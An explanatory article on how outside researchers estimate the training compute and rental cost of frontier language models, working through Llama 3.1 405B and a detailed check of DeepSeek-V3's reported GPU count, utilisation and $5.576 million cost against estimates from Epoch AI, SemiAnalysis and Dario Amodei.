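# How Outside Experts Estimate the Compute and Cost of Training Frontier AI Models

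## What outside estimates measure, and the two basic calculations

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the model predicts each next token (a short piece of text) and the parameters are corrected after every batch of text. Training the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models, requires thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

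*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. If performance follows compute, anyone who wants to forecast AI progress, compare companies or judge a claim about cost needs to know how much compute went into a model. Developers seldom disclose this in full, so outside researchers work from partial information, such as a GPU count, a budget or the power supply of a data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of models with their estimated training compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, follows the chip industry, and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, shares such calculations in public posts.

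### Run, rent, cluster, fleet and budget

People who ask what a model "took to train" may mean any of five things:

1. The compute of the final training run, in FLOP. This is the training that produced the released model, without the experiments and failed runs before it.
2. The rental cost of that run, meaning its GPU-hours multiplied by a market price per GPU-hour. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running, or reserved, for one hour. Some estimates use amortised cost instead, which charges the run with a share of the hardware's purchase price.)
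3. The size of the cluster, the number of connected chips that worked on the run together.
4. The developer's whole fleet, including the chips that serve users and run experiments.
5. The developer's yearly spending on compute of every kind.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good first example because Meta published so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the final training run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, in a cluster of 24,000. Meta's model card for the family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, renting that much time would cost about $62 million. These figures aren't enough to calculate how many GPUs Meta had in total or what it spent on compute in 2024.

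Arguments about cost are often about which of the five quantities someone meant. When headlines gave "$6M" as the price of training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, SemiAnalysis objected that the sum covered only the GPU cost of the pre-training run, and put the company's hardware spending over its history at well above $500 million. Both numbers can be right, because they measure different things. A budget estimate can also be built up from individual training runs. For OpenAI, Epoch AI gave each model a range of FLOP (10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o) and converted the ranges into cloud costs with a standard utilisation and a standard price per GPU-hour. Such estimates depend on the FLOP of each run, which can be calculated in two basic ways.

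### Counting the operations

The first calculation needs only the model's size and the amount of training text. Almost all of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. When a token passes through the model (the forward pass), the chip multiplies each of these parameters by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations add up to 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

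Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. It costs twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code-writing model, gives in a sentence. At each layer the chip has to compute one set of gradients (the size and direction of the corrections) for the layer's parameters and another for the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs those to compute its own. Each is a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass. Two of them make 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and with the forward pass the total is 6:

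training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Updating the parameters adds almost no computation, since it happens once per batch and Meta's batches held 16 million tokens for most of the run. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which some authors and software tools count as a single operation. Nvidia counts it as two when it states the speed of its chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does the same so that the two methods yield comparable totals. Mixing the conventions puts an estimate off by a factor of two.

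The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. These models split part of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so they are left out of the count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the 6-times rule to more than a dozen open models, including Trinity Large. That model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly the same total size and trained on slightly fewer tokens, but it needed 29 times as much compute because it is a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token. Estimators therefore need to know which kind of model a press release describes before they can make much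 use of its parameter count.

One thing the formula leaves out is part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The comparisons between tokens involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters leaves them out. The compute they take per token grows with the sequence length, which is the amount of text the model processes at once. *CWM* puts the extra training compute per token at 6 × sequence length × model width × number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small when the width is well above a twelfth of the sequence length, as it was in their models and still is in most ordinary pre-training. The term is not small when a model is trained on very long documents.

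A more recent gap is the omission of training done after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from ordinary text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters (501.3 billion in total) and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Reflection then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 7 million GPU-hours that the estimate from pre-training tokens leaves out. This work is part of the final training run as defined above. An estimator could ignore such a stage for a 2020 model, but the omission may be large for a 2026 model, and few developers publish enough to fill it.

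### Counting the hardware

The second way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time gives GPU-hours, which developers sometimes report directly. Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful model arithmetic, and it is usually the least certain part of the estimate.

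A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so the same chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. Assuming FP8 for a run that used BF16, with the same utilisation, therefore doubles the compute estimate. Data sheets also list higher peaks that assume sparsity, a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. Epoch considers these peaks relevant only to running a finished model.

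When developers do not name the number format, estimators guess it from the date and the kind of developer. For its image model iGPT-L, OpenAI reported only that training took "roughly 2500 V100-days". Epoch assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the model in 2020. It used the V100's 125 TFLOP/s in that format and assumed 30% utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The last two factors are educated guesses. Epoch does not adjust the total for format, so an FP8 operation and an FP32 operation each count as one FLOP in its database.

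Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory, which has sped up less over the years than arithmetic has, and, in large clusters, for results from other chips over a network. Estimators have used very different figures for the share of peak speed that chips achieve. Epoch's earlier article recommended 30% for language models and collected values from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's current guidance, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) derived 49% for Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B from a single sentence in Meta's paper that gave the model's size, the type of GPU and a speed of 380 tokens per second per GPU.

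GPT-3's utilization was 25%, which is below this range. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30 to 50% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.2 to 2.

Reported utilisation also comes in two versions. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations the model requires, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts the repeated ones. The two figures were close for its trillion-parameter model, at 56.3% and 57.0%, because the paper's method avoids most of the repetition. Older training software often repeated the entire forward pass, which is why the training-time formula that came with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software,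 has a factor of 8 where the operation count has a factor of 6. Treating the hardware figure from such a run as MFU overstates training compute by a third.

### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta's model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta very probably used the same formula, so the agreement is weak evidence that the formula is accurate.

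The GPU-hours provide a better test. The 30.84 million hours come to 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds. At the BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and applied Epoch's typical utilization of 30 to 50% would have estimated between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the run. At worst, that estimate would have been 45% too high.

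Since both sides are known here, one can solve for utilisation by dividing 3.79 × 10²⁵ by 1.10 × 10²⁶, which gives about 35%. Meta reports a higher MFU of 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 when training on long sequences. This calculation doesn't explain the difference.

Attention accounts for some of it. Meta takes its definition of MFU from the same source as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, and that definition counts everything in a forward and backward pass, including attention, which the 6-times rule leaves out. With Meta's 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula in *CWM* adds 4% to the operations. NVIDIA's published count for the same model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence, which is 9% above the rule. Most of the difference between 4% and 9% arises because some counts include comparisons with later tokens,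 which make up half of the total and are unnecessary because a token attends only to earlier ones.

Lost time accounts for much of the remaining difference. MFU measures speed only while a run is active, but GPU-hours normally keep accruing while a job restarts. Meta's GPUs did useful training for somewhat over 90% of the elapsed time, with 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. Excluding attention lowers the reported 41% to 38–39%, and multiplying that by 90% gives 34–35%, which matches the calculation from GPU-hours.

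The two estimates may not agree as closely as they appear to. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens at sequence lengths that grew in stages from 8,192 to 131,072. At the longest length, attention adds two-thirds to the compute per token. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these 800 billion. If they are extra, the rule gives 5% more FLOP and the implied utilisation rises to 36%. Meta also doesn't state whether the 30.84 million hours include fine-tuning. But each correction is only a few percent and they partly cancel, so the two estimates are still consistent. Epoch applied both methods to a handful of models and likewise found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers the operation count wherever the inputs are available, because that method requires no guess about utilisation.

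Copying errors can distort an estimate more than any of this. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, reported that the 405B model took 39.3 million GPU-hours and trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The hours are Meta's total for three models of different sizes. The token count is the optimum Meta calculated from its scaling laws for a model of 402 billion parameters, which it did not follow exactly. Those inputs lower the implied utilisation to 29%, and a reader might conclude that Meta ran its cluster inefficiently.

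### One run, many cluster sizes

GPU-hours are the product of a number of GPUs and a duration, so dividing them by the duration gives the average number of GPUs in use. The 30.84 million hours are compatible with any row of this table, and with everything in between:

| GPUs in use throughout | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 157 |
| 16,384 | 78 |
| 24,576 | 52 |
| 100,000 | 13 |

According to a footnote in Meta's paper, pre-training used at most 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in Meta's cluster. This implies that the run took at least 78 days, if all the GPU-hours belong to it. The paper's list of interruptions covers 54 days, which Notebookcheck took as roughly the length of the training. Dividing 30.84 million GPU-hours by 54 days gives about 23,800 GPUs. Without the 16,000 figure, an outsider could easily have accepted that result because it nearly matches the size of the cluster.

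In practice, adding chips does not shorten a run in exact proportion. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, its utilisation fell from 43% to 41% because each group of chips had a smaller share of the batch to work on, so doubling the cluster did not quite halve the time. A run on 100,000 GPUs would presumably have needed more GPU-hours than the table assumes. But this effect is small compared with the range of durations that an outsider has to consider. Karpathy wrote, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that frontier capability "is supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". Cluster size is a workable shorthand if everyone trains for about the same number of weeks. It cannot replace an estimate of the run, since a developer with a quarter of the chips can use about the same compute by training for four times as long.

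### How sure an estimate is

Epoch labels the entries in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". "Confident" means Epoch is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. At the same 90% level, the factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". A Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousandfold range.

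An entry's label depends on the number and size of the assumptions behind it. An entry counts as Confident if the developer reported the values directly, or reported enough for an estimator to calculate them without guessing. It also counts if utilisation is the only unknown, because the difference between 30% and 50% is small compared with a factor of 3. Llama 3.1 405B would qualify as Confident by either method.

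MedBERT, a medical language model, is an example of the middle label. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100, so the chip count and training time are known exactly, but they did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. That omission alone can change the compute estimate fourfold. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished facts. Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For models with even less documentation, Epoch sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores.

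Epoch gives each database entry one confidence label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a low confidence label because someone had to guess its dataset size. Filtering the database by label will discard some good compute figures along with the bad ones.

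## DeepSeek-V3: checking a reported 2,048 GPUs and $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of that year. It also lists the hardware (2,048 H800 GPUs), the GPU-hours, the number of training tokens and a cost of $5.576 million, so outsiders could check the figures against each other. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls.

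### Karpathy's 16,000 GPUs

Within days, Karpathy described V3 as a frontier-grade model "trained on a joke of a budget", in a post quoted in Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* reproduces the comparison behind that remark. Karpathy said that frontier capability was supposed to take about 16,000 GPUs, and that the clusters companies were then bringing up had more like 100,000. He gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours. V3 looked like a stronger model and had taken 2.8 million, which he summed up as about 11 times less compute.

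He said V3 would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints" if it also did well in informal testing and in rankings based on users' votes. That praise was for how well DeepSeek used the chips it had, and it doesn't imply that other developers could stop building large clusters. By late January 2025, DeepSeek's next model had set off a wider argument about whether AI companies were overspending, and Karpathy had made clear that he saw value in large clusters. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) quotes him as saying that he "would never bet against compute as the upper bound for achievable intelligence". He meant compute for both the final training run and the experiments that produce better algorithms.

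His factor of 11 compares GPU-hours, and the two runs can also be compared in FLOP and in days:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million | 11.1 |
| Training compute (6-times rule) | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPUs | up to 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Days, with all GPUs running throughout | 78 | 57 | 1.4 |

The first two ratios agree because each GPU-hour yielded about as many useful operations at DeepSeek as at Meta. DeepSeek could have gotten up to twice as many, since it did most of V3's arithmetic in FP8 and Meta used BF16, but dividing FLOP by GPU-seconds gives 343 trillion useful operations per second for each of DeepSeek's GPUs during pre-training and 341 trillion for each of Meta's. The whole saving in GPU-hours therefore came from V3 needing fewer operations. It has 10.9 times fewer active parameters than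 Llama and trained on slightly fewer tokens (14.8 trillion against 15.6 trillion).

DeepSeek could train V3 on a small cluster because the model needed little compute. At the speed Meta achieved per GPU, 2,048 GPUs would have needed 627 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who wants to use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a few months still needs a cluster like Meta's.

### Is the reported run plausible?

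Many people did not believe DeepSeek's numbers. Epoch AI took up the suspicion that the company had understated its training cost, and checked the reported hardware against the operations the model required. The 6-times rule gives the operations:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek needed 3.7 days per trillion tokens, so pre-training lasted about 55 days. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second for each H800. At that speed, 2,048 GPUs could have performed 1.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 55 days. Training the model used between 22 and 23% of this, which Epoch AI rounded to 23% utilisation.

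That utilisation is low, which is evidence against underreporting. The model's size and the number of training tokens determine how many operations the training required. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many GPU-hours for the same training, its utilisation would have been about 11%, which is hard to believe of a team that wrote its own communication software to save time. Epoch AI concluded that the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

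The check depends on two inputs from DeepSeek, the model's size and the number of training tokens. Outsiders can confirm the size from the model files, which anyone can download. Epoch AI multiplied 58 layers by 256 experts, three matrices per expert and the dimensions of each matrix (2,048 by 7,168). This gives about 653 billion parameters in the experts alone, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The files don't show the number of training tokens. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $6 million figure but noted that nobody outside DeepSeek can verify the token count. If DeepSeek had understated tokens and GPU-hours by the same factor, the implied utilisation would still be 23%, so the check would not reveal the understatement. Epoch AI trusts the token count because 14.8 trillion is in line with other models of this scale.

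Some of the doubt about V3's reported compute arose because the model performed so well. Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the gap to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 lacks many of V3's architectural improvements, but was less sure how much of it came from better training data. This explanation is reasonable, but it can't be used to check the compute figure because nobody has independently measured the effect of those improvements.

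### Where the utilisation went

Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because their experts sit on different GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so almost every token had to travel to other GPUs and back at almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated the traffic from sending tokens to their experts during the forward pass. Each token is a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers and goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of this data had crossed the network between servers at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, sending it would have taken more than 11 days. With sending the results back and the backward pass included, communication could easily have taken longer than the entire 55-day run.

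DeepSeek avoided most of this. It sent tokens to experts in FP8, which halves the bytes, and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right GPUs. Under Epoch AI's method, these two measures reduce the 11 days to 3 or less. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that GPUs process one batch of tokens while another is in transit.

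*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that one training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when GPUs sat idle waiting for work from other stages of the model. Up to 20 of the processing blocks on each GPU handled communication and were unavailable for the model's arithmetic. These losses help explain why using FP8 did not give DeepSeek more useful operations per GPU-hour than Meta got.

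### From 23% to 44%

Zhao and colleagues also reported that V3's utilisation was 43.73%, about twice Epoch AI's estimate. Both percentages describe the same training speed, and converting one to the other leaves no unexplained difference.

Epoch AI's peak was a guess about the hardware. Nvidia sold the H800 as a PCIe card, which fits a standard server slot, and as a faster SXM module, which needs a dedicated board. Epoch AI assumed the card. DeepSeek's original report described servers in which NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's own high-speed connections, join eight GPUs, and this arrangement already pointed to the module. Zhao and colleagues confirm that it was SXM. An H800 of this type computes as fast as an H100 in the formats that matter here, so the H100's peak figures apply:

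| Peak used | TFLOP/s per GPU | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, PCIe card (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1,500 | 23% |
| FP8, SXM module | 1,979 | 17% |
| BF16, SXM module | 989 | 35% |

Correcting the hardware makes the gap wider, since 17% is further from 43.73% than 23% was. But DeepSeek measured its utilisation against the BF16 peak, even though V3's largest multiplications ran in FP8. The remaining steps concern which operations to count:

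1. The 6-times rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token. At 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, this is 35% of the BF16 peak.
2. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token at a sequence length of 4,096, because they include attention. This raises the speed to 385 TFLOP/s, or 38.94% of the peak.
3. Including the unnecessary comparisons with later tokens brings the total to 432 TFLOP/s and 43.73%.

The training speed reported in the paper confirms these steps. DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, or 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. Multiplying that by 250 billion FLOP per token gives 385 TFLOP/s, as in the second step. Using 222 billion instead gives 342 TFLOP/s, almost exactly what the GPU-hours implied.

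The BF16 percentage is useful for comparing V3 with Llama, for which Meta reported 38 to 43% against the same peak. But it overstates how much of the chip's capacity DeepSeek used, because most of the arithmetic ran in FP8, which has twice the peak speed. The percentage based on the full FP8 peak slightly understates it, because DeepSeek kept attention and a few other parts of the model in more precise formats. The choice doesn't affect the compute estimate here, because Epoch AI calculated the FLOP from parameters and tokens and used the hardware only as a check.

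An estimator who had only the GPU-hours and applied the usual 30 to 50% utilization to the FP8 peak would get between 5.7 × 10²⁴ and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.7 to 2.9 times too high. Applying the same percentages to the BF16 peak gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴, a range that contains the right answer. The usual utilization range comes largely from runs in 16-bit formats, and the V3 case suggests that estimators should adjust it for FP8.

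The choice of peak can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average speed of 558 TFLOP/s on H100s and gives this as both 56% of Nvidia's stated peak and 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the highest speed that real matrix multiplications reach on the chip. Dividing V3's 343 TFLOP/s by 794.5 gives 43%, but the match with DeepSeek's number is a coincidence, because DeepSeek used a different peak and a different count of operations.

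DeepSeek's reported total for pre-training, 2.664 million GPU-hours, leaves no room for interruptions. It is exactly the 180,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek gives per trillion tokens, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, the run would have taken 54.3 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours without stopping. DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the training speed rather than taking it from the cluster's records. The company reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but hardware can fail without forcing that. If DeepSeek had lost a tenth of its time to stoppages, roughly as Meta did, the true total would be about 300,000 GPU-hours higher. It probably lost less, because its cluster had an eighth as many GPUs and so fewer parts that could break.

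### What $5.576 million pays for

DeepSeek's figure is the rental cost of the final training run, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training accounts for 96% of the total. The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) would have taken the cluster about two and a half hours.

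DeepSeek used its own GPUs, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out, so the $5.6 million is what a customer would have paid for the run at that price. The total is proportional to the hourly price, so it would be $4.2 million at $1.50 and $8.4 million at $3.

In the same paragraph as the total, DeepSeek wrote that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers train a model with and without some feature to see what the feature contributes. Many of the headlines omitted this exclusion.

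One of these experiments is documented well enough for a rough estimate. Before committing to FP8, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models and compared the results with BF16 training. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, the previous model, which has 21 billion active parameters, and the tests ran for about a trillion tokens. The 6-times rule gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for one such run and 2.5 × 10²³ for the FP8 and BF16 runs together, or 8% of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek had also developed its way of compressing attention data and its arrangement of experts for V2, and V3 reused both.

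During post-training, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series of reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for this stage are too few to include that model's own training, so V3 benefited from compute that its reported cost leaves out. Estimating the cost of training R1 requires separate evidence.

### Fifty thousand Hopper GPUs

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published much larger estimates. It believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and it estimated the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. SemiAnalysis wrote "This is wrong" about the $6 million figure, but its objection was only that people had mistaken one part of the cost for the whole.

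Hopper is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips, and the H100 is only one of them. heise online's *DeepSeek* lists the fleet that SemiAnalysis had in mind, which comes to 60,000 GPUs once the older A100s are included:

| Chip | Number | Difference from the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Previous generation |
| H100 | 10,000 | None |
| H800 | 10,000 | Same computing speed, slower links between chips |
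| H20 | 30,000 | Much less computing power, full-speed links |

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and heise online suggested that he had misunderstood the figure of 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote to his essay. The correction matters quite a lot for training, although Amodei wrote in the footnote that it "doesn't change the situation much". Estimators often restate mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s count in full, but the H20s, which make up three-fifths of the supposed Hopper fleet, count for only a small fraction each. The fleet would therefore be much closer to 20,000 H100-equivalents than to 50,000.

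The evidence for these numbers is uneven. SemiAnalysis dates High-Flyer's investment in 10,000 A100s to 2021, before the export controls. DeepSeek itself has confirmed 2,048 H800s. For the rest, SemiAnalysis states what it believes and refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a product it sells. To support its H20 figure, it notes that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in nine months, which shows that enough existed but not how many DeepSeek bought, and it describes at least some of DeepSeek's as orders. The H100 figure is the most doubtful. The United States never allowed H100 sales to China, so DeepSeek could have obtained them only through smuggling, as Amodei pointed out. He also noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article, had claimed more than 50,000 Hoppers as early as November 2024,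 before V3 was released, so the estimate wasn't invented in response to V3. It is still one firm's estimate, and outsiders can't rework it as they can Epoch AI's.

Even if every number in SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figures. SemiAnalysis counted a fleet that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, spread over several sites and used for trading, research, training and serving users. DeepSeek reported only the cluster it used for one training run. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's reported 2.8 million are 0.6% of that. A company could own all those GPUs and still train V3 on 2,048 of them in eight weeks. To contradict DeepSeek, SemiAnalysis would need evidence that the run used more GPUs or more time, and it offers none. It also describes the $6 million as the cost of pre-training alone, which is slightly wrong because the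 figure includes the two later stages.

Zhao and colleagues, engineers at DeepSeek, later wrote that the network they built for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over two thousand. This suggests that DeepSeek wanted a bigger cluster and could not get the chips for it. That is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, although it might have divided them among several sites and uses. Because the statement covers only one network, it is consistent with either account and doesn't establish how many GPUs DeepSeek had elsewhere.

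SemiAnalysis's figures can also be used to check DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing $1.6 billion by 60,000 GPUs gives about $26,700 per GPU, including its share of the server. Assuming four years of constant use, a common lifetime, that is $0.76 per hour. SemiAnalysis doesn't state the period that the $944 million of operating costs covers. If it is also four years, they add $0.45, for a total of $1.21 per GPU-hour. If it is one year, they add $1.80, for a total of $2.56. These are averages over a mixed fleet, and real GPUs are idle some of the time, which raises the cost of each useful hour. Still, $2 falls within the range, so SemiAnalysis's much larger totals give no reason to reject DeepSeek's $5.6 million as the price of the run.

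An American AI company's yearly spending should be compared with DeepSeek's whole budget. Newspaper readers who compared it with V3's $6 million could easily conclude that DeepSeek was hundreds of times more efficient. Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips would be within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. But this conclusion depends on the estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which he was uncertain about.

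### Was the cost on trend?

Amodei's essay also makes a narrower comparison, between individual training runs. He was defending export controls on chips and runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, so he had an interest in showing that V3 was not extraordinary. He also had figures about his own company's model that nobody else could supply.

He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 4 each year, as developers improve their algorithms and use better hardware. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he thought a model as good as Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then be 3 to 4 times cheaper. V3 was worse than those models. He put the gap at a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much to train even before the fall in costs. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so he considered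 it "totally normal" for a model like V3 to cost 8 times less than American models from a year earlier. In his view, V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His factor of 8 requires a full year between the two training runs, but his own dates put them 7 to 10 months apart. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, about two months before it. He also gives 7 to 10 months as the lag in DeepSeek's performance. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 in 7 months and 3.2 in 10. With the factor of 2 for quality, the trend implies that Sonnet should have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times as much as V3.

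He declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so the test has to cover several readings of "a few $10M's":

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Times V3's $5.576 million | Against 8 times | Against 4.5 to 6.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | Behind trend | Behind trend |
| $30 million | 5.4 | Behind trend | On trend |
| $40 million | 7.2 | Slightly behind | Slightly ahead |
| $50 million | 9.0 | Slightly ahead | Ahead |

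Amodei's numbers support the claim that V3 was roughly on trend, since it is within a factor of about 2 of the prediction in every row, but not that it was on trend "at best". With the gap of 7 to 10 months, V3 was ahead of trend if Sonnet cost more than about $35 million, which is a natural reading of his phrase. The comparison may also mix two kinds of cost, because he doesn't say whether Sonnet's figure is a rental cost like DeepSeek's or includes anything beyond the final run.

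Much of the argument depends on the factor of 2 for quality. Without it, the trend predicts a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times, and V3 would be ahead of trend even if Sonnet had cost $20 million. V3 and Sonnet scored similarly on DeepSeek's benchmarks. *DeekSeek v3 the Six Million Dollar Model*, an early assessment, cites alternative benchmarks and users' reports that V3 was worse than Sonnet but plausibly on GPT-4o's level. This evidence supports a quality discount relative to Sonnet but can't establish its size, and it makes the same discount relative to GPT-4o questionable. Epoch AI, which had no competing model, reached a view close to Amodei's, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

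The annual rate is also uncertain. Amodei mentions an estimate of 1.68 times a year that his team at OpenAI published in 2020, but it covered only algorithms and he considered it out of date. At that rate, V3 would have been ahead of trend in every row of the table.

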